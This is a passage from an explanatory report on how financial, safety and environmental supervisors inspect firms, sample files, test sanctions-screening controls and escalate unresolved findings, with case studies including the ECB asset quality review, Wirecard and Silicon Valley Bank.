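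This is strong evidence that supervision matters, because the examiners left for reasons unrelated to how risky the institutions were. The reversal in 1986 also makes it less likely that something else about the region was responsible, although a local boom could have ended around the same time. The study cannot separate the effect of on-site examinations from that of other supervision, because the district lost both.

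### Workplaces in California and factories in India

The effect of workplace safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint. Injuries might fall the next year even without a visit, because the previous year was unusually bad. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

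California's workplace safety agency selected some of its inspections at random, which avoided this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The study found no effect on sales, employment or the firms' survival.

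More inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator was visiting many factories less often than its own rules required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the regulator at 960 plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly selected group of plants, and also assigned the extra visits at random. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance improved only slightly. The regulator also found no more of the extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit.

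The regulator usually concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. These could receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. But they found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would have helped it choose visits more effectively.

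Supervisors still need some random visits to check how well they choose which firms to inspect. But random visits seem a poor use of most of an inspection budget when a few firms cause much of the harm and the supervisor has some idea which ones.

### Why some inspections work better than others

The consequences of a finding seem to explain much of the difference. In Portugal, a bank had to set aside money for the losses that inspectors uncovered, so it then had little reason to keep a failing borrower in business. In Gujarat, only extreme polluters usually faced serious costs. In an earlier version of their study, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that inspections in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much, on average, as ordinary inspections, because they were less likely to involve an extreme polluter. Most of the additional citations probably gave plants little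 reason to change. The Norwegian agency had a similar problem when it announced more frequent audits but usually responded to violations with a warning.

The effect of adding or removing inspections also depends on how many there already are. The savings institutions went from regular supervision to almost none, whereas the plants in Gujarat received extra visits from a regulator that was already watching the worst polluters closely. The first few inspections probably achieve more than later ones, particularly if the supervisor chooses them well. A study of what happens when examiners leave therefore cannot show how much a supervisor would gain by doubling the number of examiners.

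Firms may also benefit more from some improvements than from others. An employer that prevents injuries saves on compensation, so it has a reason to maintain the improvement after the inspector leaves, whereas a factory that cuts pollution pays the cost while its neighbours get most of the benefit. This would help explain why random visits worked in California and achieved little in Gujarat, but the studies did not test it directly. They also differ in country, decade and industry, so it is impossible to say how much each explanation contributes.

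For a supervisor with a limited budget, it may be better to make each finding more costly to ignore before paying for more visits.

### Staged visits

Southern Water was able to stage its no-flow visits because staff could work out when samplers were due. Managers can also stage a visit more subtly, by putting their best team on duty, postponing a difficult job or telling employees how to answer questions.

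Inspectors can look for signs of this. Output, staffing or error rates during the visit may differ from those in the weeks before and after. Several people may give the same answer in the same words, or a manager may insist on attending every interview. Documents may be new, or all have the same revision date. None of these proves deception, since a firm may update its documents because the inspectors' request showed they were out of date. But they are good reasons to check system logs, which record when staff did something, or to return without notice.

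### Inspectors who grow close to the firm

An inspector who spends years at one firm may come to see its problems as its managers do. The inspector depends on the staff for information, likes many of them and may hope for a job there. Resident inspectors are particularly at risk because they work among the people they inspect. The same can happen to a visiting team if the supervisor always sends the same people.

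The change may be gradual and hard to prove. One sign is that an inspector's findings become fewer or milder while accidents, complaints or other independent data do not improve. Another is that a replacement inspector quickly finds old problems. Inspectors may also repeatedly accept the same explanation, as the FAA did with Boeing's suppliers, or defend the firm to their own colleagues.

Wills lists several remedies, including moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years, making them wait before they can work for a firm they supervised, and asking other organisations to review their work. The drawback of rotation is that a new inspector needs time to learn how a complicated firm works and which explanations to doubt. If inspectors leave one at a time, those who remain can pass on what they know.

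### When the result depends on the inspector's day

Honest inspectors can also reach different results for reasons unrelated to the firm. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors recorded more violations at a place if the previous one they visited had poor or worsening compliance.

Inspectors also recorded about 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, the fourth restaurant of the day would have about 9% fewer violations recorded than an identical restaurant visited first. Inspections that risked running past the end of a shift produced 5.1% fewer violations.

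These effects are small for one restaurant, but they can distort a comparison between firms if some always get the late appointments. A supervisor can detect the problem by comparing results across inspectors, times of day and positions in the schedule. It can then limit the number of visits in a day, inspect the riskiest places first or randomize the order. Randomizing stops the same firms from benefiting every time, though it does not make a tired inspector more thorough.

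It is unclear whether the same thing happens in inspections that last for weeks, where a team can return to a subject the next morning. Checking the draft report, as the ECB does, may correct uneven grades, but it cannot reveal a problem that a tired inspector never wrote down.

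## Sampling files and testing controls with known cases

In a file review, a team decides in advance which records to read and what to look for in each, so differences between inspectors matter less. If the team chooses the records well, it can estimate how often staff depart from a procedure across thousands of cases it hasn't read.

But a file review covers only what the firm has recorded. If a bank fails to recognise a customer as a criminal, it has no file on the failure. Examiners need to test a control with known cases to find out what it misses.

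### From a list of cases to a finding

Examiners start by defining the population, the full set of cases they want to draw a conclusion about. "All company loans outstanding on 31 December" is a more useful definition than "the bank's high-risk customers", because the bank decides which customers count as high-risk. In May 2025 the Dutch central bank fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million for serious deficiencies in its controls against money laundering. The central bank had examined how bunq monitored customers whose files bunq itself had marked as high-risk, according to nocash.ro's *Online bank Bunq has received a €2.6 million fine* (2025). Those files were a sensible place to look for failures, but they could not show whether bunq had wrongly marked other high-risk customers as low-risk.

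The examiners then need a complete list of the population. To check that nothing is missing, they can compare the list's total with the accounts and look for gaps in the serial numbers. They can also take a case from outside evidence, such as a customer's letter of complaint or a payment on a bank statement, and check that it appears on the list. Asking for the files that match the listed cases would not reveal omissions, since it only confirms that those cases exist.

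Next, examiners choose which files to read. In a random selection, every file has the same chance of being chosen, so the result applies to the whole population, within a margin of error. In a stratified selection, examiners divide the files into groups, for instance by size or risk, and draw at random within each group. This lets them read more of the files that matter most and still calculate an overall result. In a risk-targeted selection, they pick the files that look worst, which finds more problems but does not show how common those problems are.

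All examiners use the same checklist, preferably with questions that have definite answers, such as whether an independent valuer appraised the building within the past year. The checklist should also allow the answer "cannot tell from the file", because a firm benefits from keeping poor records if examiners count unclear files as passes.

A second reader then reviews some of the same files without seeing the first reader's answers. If the readers disagree about one file in five, the checklist is probably ambiguous, and a reported failure rate of 4% would mean very little.

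Examiners call a file that fails the checklist an exception. They need to classify exceptions by seriousness and cause, because a single failure rate would not distinguish a missing signature on a sound loan from a loan the bank should have recognised as bad.

Only the randomly selected files can support an estimate for the unread ones. Suppose a bank has lent €500 million to its ten largest borrowers and €1 billion to everyone else. Examiners read the files of all ten and find €30 million of losses that the bank has not recorded. They also read a random €100 million of the other loans and find €2 million of unrecorded losses, a rate of 2%. Applying that rate to the €900 million they have not read gives another €18 million, for a total of €50 million in unrecorded losses. If they had combined the two groups, the rate would have been €32 million out of €600 million, or 5.3%, and they would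 have estimated €48 million of losses in the unread loans instead of €18 million.

### How many files to read

Suppose a firm has N files, of which D are bad, and examiners read n of them at random. There are C(N, n) different selections they could make, where C(N, n) stands for the number of ways to choose n things from N. If a selection contains no bad file, all n files must come from the N − D good ones, which is possible in C(N − D, n) ways. Every selection is equally likely, so the chance of finding no bad file is:

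P(none) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

If 2 of 10 files are bad and examiners read 3 at random, there are 120 possible selections. Of these, 56 contain only good files, so the examiners have a 47% chance of missing both bad ones.

When the population is very large, removing a few files hardly changes the proportion of bad ones, and the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of files that are bad. If 5% are bad, the chance that 59 files are all good is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So examiners who read 59 files and find nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. This means that if the rate were 5% or more, a clean sample of this size would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%.

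If one of the 59 files is bad, the sample no longer supports the claim. The examiners would need 93 files with no more than one failure to support it, and they should decide on the larger sample beforehand. An examiner who keeps adding files until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass some firms that should fail.

The size of the population makes surprisingly little difference. If a firm has only 400 files and 20 of them are bad, which is again 5%, examiners must read 55 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The failure rate that they want to rule out matters much more:

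| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean files needed from a very large population |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the extreme case, only one file is bad, and the chance of catching it is the share of files that the examiners read. A 95% chance therefore requires reading 380 files out of 400. If the firm has 10,000 files, reading 400 gives a 4% chance.

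Samples are therefore good for measuring routine compliance, such as whether staff usually obtain the required valuation, but bad for finding a rare, serious lapse. A clean sample of 59 is reassuring if a 4% failure rate would be tolerable, but offers very little reassurance if one failure could cause a disaster. Examiners can read the file on every important decision when there are only a few, as there might be with an AI developer's decisions to release a major model. With many decisions, they have to look for rare lapses in other ways, such as through complaints, incident logs, staff who come forward, or software that searches every record for contradictions.

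The calculation also assumes that examiners recognise every bad file they read. If they recognise only 80% of them, the chance that 59 sampled files all appear clean when 5% of all files are bad rises from 4.8% to 9%. Having a second person read the same files helps examiners estimate how often they miss bad ones, although both readers can overlook the same thing.

### The ECB's asset quality review

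The largest file review of this kind took place in 2014, when the ECB was about to start supervising the euro area's biggest banks and wanted to know whether it could rely on their accounts. A bank reports the value of its loans minus provisions, the money it sets aside for losses. If it sets aside too little, it overstates its assets and its capital.

The asset quality review covered the assets of 130 banks as of 31 December 2013. The banks held €22 trillion, too much to check file by file. According to the *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (ECB, 2014), the ECB and national authorities first selected 818 portfolios, groups of similar loans such as one bank's lending to shipping companies. They chose the portfolios where serious misstatements seemed most likely, and these made up 57% of the banks' risk-weighted assets.

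Under the ECB's *Asset Quality Review Phase 2 Manual* (2014), each bank supplied a list of the loans in every selected portfolio, and the review teams tested the list before they drew a sample from it. They looked for entries that contradicted one another, such as a loan more than 90 days overdue that the bank still listed as performing. They also compared the December 2013 list with the December 2012 list. If a struggling borrower had received a lower interest rate or more time to repay, the bank had probably made a concession to avoid a default and should have marked the loan accordingly.

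A bank gained nothing by leaving data out. If it could not supply information on part of a portfolio, the teams had to treat that part's entire reported value as misstated. If it could not resolve doubts about hidden concessions, the teams had to draw four times as many files from the loans that appeared healthy. These checks were good at finding contradictions, but they would probably have missed a loan that was absent from both years' lists.

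The teams divided each portfolio into seven risk classes, from loans in default for more than a year to loans with no sign of trouble, and then divided each class by size. They read the files of the ten largest borrowers in every class. They drew random samples from the rest, taking a larger share of the big and risky loans. In the manual's example of a portfolio of large companies, they would read 8% of the healthy loans in one of the lower size bands but all of those in the top band. They left out the smallest 5% of borrowers and some others whose loans were very unlikely to be misstated, such as companies with strong credit ratings.

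A portfolio generally required a sample of 250 to 450 files to keep the sampling error below 5% of the corrected provisions, with at least 90% assurance. If the correct provisions for a portfolio were €100 million, for example, the estimate was meant to be within about €5 million of that figure at least nine times out of ten.

The readers came from national authorities and outside audit firms, but nobody could review a bank they normally audited or supervised. They checked each borrower against a list of warning signs, such as missed payments or too little income to cover the debt. If they found a warning sign, they assessed whether the borrower could still pay in full and on time. If the borrower couldn't, they reclassified the loan as non-performing and calculated how much the bank should have set aside.

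#### What the readers found

The teams reviewed 119,120 borrowers. They reclassified 6,094 as non-performing, or 12.2% of the reviewed borrowers whom the banks had reported as performing. The proportion ranged from 6% to 32% across countries. The teams deliberately read more files on large and risky loans, so the 12.2% figure does not apply to all the borrowers whom the banks had reported as performing.

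The teams increased provisions for the files they read by €16.4 billion, from €93.7 billion to €110.2 billion. They then projected the results onto unread loans in the same portfolios, group by group, which added another €10.3 billion. They could exclude borrowers they thought were too unusual to represent the others, and the ECB monitored how often they did so.

The share of the increase that came from projection varied widely. For large companies, the files accounted for €5.5 billion of the increase and the projection for €1.6 billion. For the larger small and medium-sized businesses, the files accounted for €3.6 billion and the projection for €5.6 billion, so that estimate depended more on how well the sample represented the rest. The ECB did not project results onto the portfolios it had left out, because it had chosen the portfolios it reviewed for their risk.

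For some loans, such as those to small borrowers, the teams used statistical models of groups of loans instead of reading files, which added €16.2 billion to the reduction in asset values. A review of complex securities and derivatives added €4.6 billion. The full review reduced the reported value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion.

The ECB then compared the teams' work across banks and countries. It queried about 50,000 of the files and received justifications for 28,000. The teams adjusted the other 22,000, nearly a fifth of all the files they had read. At one bank, the teams had kept 12.3% of the performing borrowers classified as performing despite at least two warning signs, compared with an average of 3% across all banks. After the ECB objected, the bank's figure fell to 6.3%. Without this second check, a borrower's classification would have depended more on which team had read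 the file.

Accounting rules often allow more than one approach, and the ECB imposed a uniform and generally cautious one, so the €47.5 billion does not measure how much banks had misreported. The teams attributed only 8% of the additional provisions from the file review to breaches of accounting standards.

The total also counts errors in only one direction. The teams could raise a portfolio's provisions but not reduce them, and they could not offset a surplus in one portfolio against a shortage in another. This matters most for the statistical models, which produced estimates lower than the bank's own provisions in 49% of the modelled portfolios and higher in 51%. Even if the banks had made only random mistakes, a review with these rules would have produced a large adjustment. The rules make sense for a supervisor that wants every portfolio to be safe, but they make the result a poor measure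 of how honest the banks had been.

Together with a stress test, the asset quality review still found that 25 banks were short of capital by a combined €24.6 billion. The stress test alone would have found a shortfall of only €11.2 billion, so checking the starting figures revealed more than half of the gap.

### How files mislead

A complete file can still be out of date. When a borrower is likely to default, the bank's loss depends on what it can get for the collateral, the property or other assets that secure the loan. The review teams looked at about 170,000 of these items, found no sufficiently recent appraisal for around 105,000, and had those valued again. Altogether, the collateral was worth about 10% less than the banks had recorded. Among the properties with new valuations, those last appraised in 2013 lost about 6% of their recorded value, while those last appraised in 2007 or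 earlier lost nearly 40%. A reviewer who checked only that each file contained an appraisal would have missed these overvaluations.

When a supervisor announces a file review, staff may also add missing notes from memory or make them up. An honest late note can be useful if it shows when it was written. Examiners can check that date against system logs or emails from the time. A risk assessment dated before a loan but created two weeks after the supervisor's letter is evidence of how the firm responded to the letter, not of how it made the loan.

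Checking a required field only for blanks does not catch placeholder entries. When the FCA reviewed how financial firms comply with sanctions, it found customer records in which staff had entered a placeholder instead of a real date of birth.

Lists can leave out the most important cases, because the same failure that caused a problem may also have kept it off the list. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes a bank where data stopped flowing properly between two internal systems. A set of transactions went unscreened for a long period, and routine monitoring did not detect the failure. An examiner who sampled from the list of screened payments would have found no sign of the problem, however many files they read. To find it, they would have had to compare that list with the payments the bank had made.

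Even with random sampling, all the evidence in a desk check may come from the firm, which is the main weakness of desk checks. If the firm has forged every document, reading them all is no better than reading 59. Outside evidence can help, as it did in another case the FCA describes. An insurer had obtained contractual assurances from a customer but later found inconsistencies in a claim. It checked independent data on ship movements and found a possible link to Russian oil. It could not resolve its doubts by asking for more information, so it reported the case.

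#### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payment processor, shows what can happen when nobody obtains outside evidence. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet total, probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in accounts that a trustee held for the company at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard was not their client and the account documents were false. The company filed for insolvency within days.

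Auditors normally confirm a cash balance by writing to the bank and having it reply directly to them. The Financial Times reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, did not do this between 2016 and 2018 for large sums that Wirecard claimed to hold at a bank in Singapore. According to the newspaper, EY instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard.

EY said that the company had been the subject of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even very thorough audits may not uncover such a fraud. That may be true of some frauds, but auditors seek direct confirmation from banks because a dishonest company can forge its bank statements. Direct confirmation works only if the auditor controls both the request and the reply. An auditor who gets the bank's contact details from the company, or accepts the reply through a trustee, may be corresponding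 with someone involved in the fraud.

Examiners reviewing files would take too long to verify every document with an outsider, but they can pick a few of the most important facts in each file, such as a balance, a test result or a delivery, and ask the other party about them. They can choose these facts at random so that the firm does not know which ones will be checked.

### Testing sanctions screening with prepared names

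Governments use sanctions to forbid banks from dealing with particular people, companies and ships. Banks usually enforce this with software that compares the names of customers and the parties to payments with official lists. Most systems use fuzzy matching, which raises an alert when two names are similar enough, even if they aren't identical. An employee then decides whether the match is real. Requiring a closer match gives staff fewer false alerts to review, but makes the software more likely to miss a sanctioned person whose name is spelled differently.

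Past files are of little use for judging whether such a system works. According to the FCA's 2026 review, 95% of the British firms that reported screening their customers had found no true matches among those customers since 2022. These firms may have had no sanctioned customers, or their software may have missed them, and their files would look the same either way. Examiners could read old alerts to check whether staff were right to dismiss them, but a name that the software missed never produced an alert.

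After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and governments greatly expanded their sanctions, the FCA developed a tool to test firms' sanctions screening systems directly. The trade body UK Finance explains that firms load synthetic data into their own screening software. The FCA knows which names in the data should trigger an alert, so it can check the results against them.

The tests exposed basic failures. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reports that some systems raised no alert for certain names on the official British list, and that some firms could not reasonably justify the omissions. Other systems missed people because of minor variations in their names.

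By 2026 the FCA could also explain many of the failures. Some systems gave a name a lower score if it included a title, which could push it below the threshold for an alert. Some excluded one-word names or names containing a digit. Others had character limits that very long names exceeded. In several cases the firms did not know why their software had missed a name and had to ask the supplier.

The FCA's headline results are harder to interpret. It reports that 90% of the alerts raised in the tests correctly identified the sanctioned party when the names matched exactly, and 75% when the names were slightly different. As worded, these are shares of the alerts, not of the names that the FCA tested. Two different measures are involved:

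detection rate = sanctioned names caught / sanctioned names in the test

accuracy of alerts = correct alerts / all alerts

Suppose a test contains 100 sanctioned names and the software raises 50 alerts, 45 of them correct. Its alerts are 90% accurate, but it has caught at most 45 of the 100 names. The published percentages therefore do not show the true detection rate. That rate may have been high, since the FCA says that firms were generally effective when names matched exactly and that results improved during the programme.

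### The Dutch tests

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, ran a similar test in 2022. Selected firms received dummy data, screened it and sent the hits back to DNB, according to *DNB investigates compliance with laws and regulations* (2022), a guide to the exercise by the consultancy Projective Group. DNB analysed the hits and gave each firm a chance to respond to its preliminary findings.

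An outside party compiled the names, and 31 banks and payment firms took part. DNB (2023) found that two-thirds performed satisfactorily, meaning they could detect most sanctioned names and transactions. The rest missed too many, and DNB expected them to fix their systems.

Most of the listed people and organisations produced a hit, and firms did particularly well with the European Union and United Nations lists. But DNB reports in its detailed findings that some firms had never loaded the Dutch government's own list of suspected terrorists into their software. Several had trouble with names that the testers had deliberately altered. Some did not know how close a match their system required, or that they could ask the supplier to change it. Many firms trusted that the system worked and did not regularly check it themselves.

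Those firms could have declared quite sincerely that they screened all their customers, without having any evidence that the screening worked.

DNB repeated the exercise in 2025 with a more thorough test of 59 institutions, this time including insurers and trust offices, which manage companies on behalf of clients. DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026) reports that 15 of them had to take remedial measures. That is about a quarter, compared with a third in the earlier test, but the tests differed and covered different kinds of firms. DNB says that systems at banks and payment firms clearly improved. It also found that firms now test their systems more often and discuss the settings more with their suppliers. It is difficult to say how much of the improvement the first test caused, because there was no untested group for comparison and sanctions received much more attention everywhere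 in those years.

### What a known-case test adds and leaves out

The main advantage of a known-case test is that examiners know how many cases the control should have caught, so they can measure its misses. They can also change one detail at a time, whereas past cases rarely differ in just one respect. If software catches a name but misses it when a title is added, the title caused the miss. Because every firm can receive the same cases, a supervisor can compare firms without worrying that some have more difficult customers.

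If a system catches all of 59 altered names chosen at random from a large collection, the same sampling arithmetic puts its miss rate for that collection below 5% with 95% confidence. But the result covers only the kinds of alteration the testers thought of. People who evade sanctions can hide behind a relative or a chain of companies, so that no sanctioned name appears in the data. In a report on using synthetic data to test controls against money laundering, the FCA (2026) lists changes in criminal behaviour among the risks of relying on such data. Testers need to keep adding new cases because criminals change their methods and because a firm that learns the old cases can adjust its software to pass.

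Firms also know they are taking a test. In the Dutch design, they ran the data and returned the results themselves, so a dishonest firm could have used stricter settings than it uses for real customers or added hits by hand. A supervisor can reduce this risk by watching the test on site, checking the settings against the system's logs, or counting false alerts, since unusually sensitive settings produce many of them.

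A test of the software does not cover what people do with its alerts. The FCA describes a bank whose system correctly raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but the bank released transactions before restricting the accounts. At another bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation and let through payments linked to sanctioned ships. Both systems could have passed a test that ended with the alert. To cover the whole process, a tester has to send a case through without telling the staff who handle it, much as aviation authorities send people through airport security with dummy weapons. This is riskier than a test with separate data, because staff may freeze a real payment or report a fictitious suspect to the police. A senior person at the firm therefore has to know about the test and be ready to stop it.

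Where a test case enters the system also matters. At the bank where data had stopped flowing between two systems, the screening software might have recognised every name in a prepared file, but the unscreened payments never reached it. A tester would have found the fault only by entering a payment where customers' payments enter and following it all the way through.

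## Getting findings fixed and escalating when they are not

A known-case test, like most checks, ends with a list of findings, the shortcomings that a firm has to fix. The firm then fixes them and often supplies the evidence that the fixes worked, so the supervisor could end up relying on another self-declaration.

### From a finding to its closure

Supervisors first grade a finding by severity, which affects how quickly the firm must act. The ECB uses four grades, while the US Federal Reserve separates "matters requiring attention" from "matters requiring immediate attention".

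The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners unusually detailed instructions for writing up findings. Under its manual *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), each finding must cover one concern and have five parts. Suppose a bank has stopped revaluing the office buildings that secure its loans. The examiners would describe the missing valuations, the cause (perhaps nobody is responsible for ordering them) and the likely consequence, such as hidden losses. They would also state what the bank has to achieve, and record who at the bank has promised to do it and by when.

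Examiners must not write "we recommend", because it makes the repair sound optional. They also must not prescribe the solution in detail, since the bank's managers are responsible for running the bank. If managers can't commit to a repair during the examination, they must do so within 30 days of receiving the letter. A bank that needs more time must ask in writing before the deadline, and examiners who agree must record why.

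Examiners normally review progress every quarter. Once the bank reports that it has finished, they check that it has made the repair and that the repair works. In the example, a new procedure would be evidence that the bank had acted, but the examiners would need some recent loan files to see whether valuations were now arriving on time. If the bank's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating and has already tested the repair, the examiners must rely substantially on its work. This saves time, but if the rating is out of date, a weak audit department could approve a repair that doesn't work.

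The OCC now requires examiners to close a finding as soon as they have confirmed that the fix works, without waiting to see whether it lasts. It argues that keeping fixed problems open distracts a bank's directors from the unfixed ones. But staff are most likely to follow a new procedure while they still remember the criticism that led to it. Boeing's problems with removing parts continued after the FAA had accepted corrections for them. The OCC can label a problem a repeat finding if it returns within three years, but somebody has to notice it first. A supervisor could close the finding promptly and still schedule a check of a small sample of files a year later.

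### Raising the pressure

Supervisors need penalties they are willing to use. Tarullo explains that in the nineteenth century the OCC's main legal remedy was to close a bank, which was too severe for a modest breach and could leave local businesses without credit. Congress later added milder remedies, including orders to stop unsafe practices (1966) and wider powers to impose fines (1978).

The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes the usual sequence today. If a bank doesn't correct a serious financial weakness in time, the OCC may ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that normally stays secret. The next step is generally a cease-and-desist order, which the OCC normally publishes and can ask a federal court to enforce. Violating the order can lead to fines, and a wilful violation is grounds for receivership, which takes the bank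 out of its owners' control. The OCC can skip steps in an emergency. It aims to present a proposed action to the bank within 180 days of starting the examination that led to it.

An order can also restrict a bank's business. Unlike a fine, a restriction can reduce the risk while the bank fixes the problem, as when the ECB required banks with faulty models to use more cautious figures. Restrictions can make managers act sooner, too. Tarullo notes that banks may address supervisors' concerns much more diligently when they need approval for a merger, because delay could ruin the deal.

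### Two penalties for late climate assessments

In most of the binding decisions that followed its 2022 climate review, the ECB threatened a penalty for each day a bank remained in breach. It announced such a penalty for the Spanish bank ABANCA (ECB, 2025) and a much larger one for Crédit Agricole of France (ECB, 2026). Neither bank had adequately assessed by its deadline whether its climate and environmental risks were material.

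| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| ECB publishes its expectations | November 2020 | November 2020 |
| ECB announces review results and letters | November 2022 | November 2022 |
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Deadline in the decision | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Days in breach | 65 | 75 |
| Penalty announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
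| Penalty per day | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |

The ECB takes a bank's daily turnover into account, which probably explains most of the difference between the two amounts. It also considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

According to the Inquirer's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures* (2026), Crédit Agricole objected that climate risk was immaterial for the group as a whole and that the detail the ECB wanted had required extensive work. The bank may be right about the size of the risk, since the penalty does not establish it. But the ECB's *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026) explains that without a proper assessment, the bank had no adequate basis for determining whether its risks were material.

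#### Whether the penalties made delay expensive

A daily penalty has to cost a firm more than it gains by waiting. If the firm will have to do the work eventually, its main gain may be the interest it earns on the money in the meantime:

daily gain from delay = cost of the work × annual interest rate / 365

At an interest rate of 5%, a bank that postpones €10 million of work gains about €1,400 a day in interest. ABANCA's penalty of €2,900 a day would therefore exceed the interest on any project costing less than about €21 million, and a risk assessment seems unlikely to cost that much. However, a bank short of specialists could gain much more than the interest by using them on other work.

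The penalty also started late. The first deadline for these assessments was generally March 2023, but ABANCA paid only for the days after its second deadline, a year later. If it also missed the first deadline, the penalty averages about €435 for each day of the whole delay. That would exceed the daily interest on a project's cost only if the project cost less than about €3 million.

The ECB had made 22 such threats, so most of the banks that received one may have complied in time. The ECB may also have overlooked some short delays or still have been working on other cases.

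#### Whether five years is too slow

The ECB penalized ABANCA five years after publishing its expectations. If the bank's 65 days in breach ran straight from the deadline, it complied in early June 2024, about three and a half years after the expectations appeared. The ECB then took another 17 months to announce the penalty. That delay did not prolong the breach, but other banks had to wait to learn that the ECB would carry out its threat.

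The slow start is easier to defend than the long gap between the letters and the binding decisions, because in 2020 few banks had much experience of measuring climate risk and the ECB needed to find out what was feasible. On the same assumption about the days in breach, both banks complied about six months after receiving a binding decision. They may have done much of the work beforehand, but the ECB could probably have saved several months by issuing the decisions soon after the first deadline passed.

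Three and a half years may be tolerable for a risk that builds up over decades, but it would be far too long for frontier AI models, whose risks can change within months. A supervisor could instead set a short, binding deadline in its first letter, particularly if the firm has broken its own published commitment and so cannot say that the expectation is new.

### Publishing violations

The ECB kept its 2022 results anonymous but named both banks it penalised. Naming a firm can also influence firms the supervisor has not visited.

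*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied this effect in American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers fined more than a set amount, generally $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cut-off had similar violations, but OSHA was likely to issue press releases only about those above it. Johnson could therefore compare other workplaces near employers on either side of the cut-off, in the same industry. After a press release, these other workplaces complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

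The cut-off makes this fairly strong evidence that publicity caused the improvement, but it is less clear why. Employers may have feared for their reputation or learned from the press releases how large the fines could be. Workers can also respond to news about a dangerous employer by leaving or demanding changes. People outside a firm often have no such leverage, so publicity may work less well for risks that fall mainly on them, as the study of British financial penalties also suggests.

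Disclosing a weakness before the firm has fixed it can also cause harm. News that a bank might struggle to repay its depositors could start a run, and details of a security flaw could help an attacker. A supervisor can avoid some of this harm by announcing that a firm has missed a deadline but withholding the technical details until the weakness is fixed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review. The Federal Reserve's list of the findings shows that fifteen had been open for more than a year and seven for more than two years, with the oldest dating from June 2019. Five of the twelve matters requiring immediate attention were more than a year old.

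In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. They also considered lowering its rating for governance, but a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they needed more evidence. They did not lower the rating until August 2022.

The lower rating should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting one, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Several offices had to review the draft, and some officials considered waiting for the results of further examinations.

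Meanwhile, the bank's condition was getting worse. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. These failures broke a rule and should have led to a finding requiring immediate attention, but supervisors treated the shortfall as merely operational. The bank had also exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, and in April 2022 it responded by changing the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day.

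Silicon Valley Bank failed sixteen months after the liquidity findings. ABANCA complied about 19 months after the ECB's letters, so even the ECB's more persistent approach might have been too slow for Silicon Valley Bank.

Closing all 31 findings also might not have saved the bank. Fifteen of them concerned technology, data security or outside suppliers, and better password controls would not have stopped a run. Only one was specifically about interest-rate risk, which was central to the failure, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the bank collapsed. They had noticed weaknesses in this area in 2020 and 2021 but raised them only as advice. Tarullo adds that examiners concentrated on how the bank managed its liquidity and paid too little attention to its actual liquidity, which was deteriorating. A supervisor that escalates findings by their number or age could therefore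 miss the most dangerous one.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff dropped an earlier plan for a memorandum about information technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much this pressure contributed to the failure. Tarullo warns that decisions which seemed reasonable at the time look worse once a bank has failed, and that the public rarely hears about banks that good supervision has saved.

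### How much discretion supervisors should have

Nearly everyone agreed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank had failed, but they disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted supervisors to act earlier on their own judgement, while others thought supervisors already used too much judgement on the wrong subjects.

#### The case for acting early

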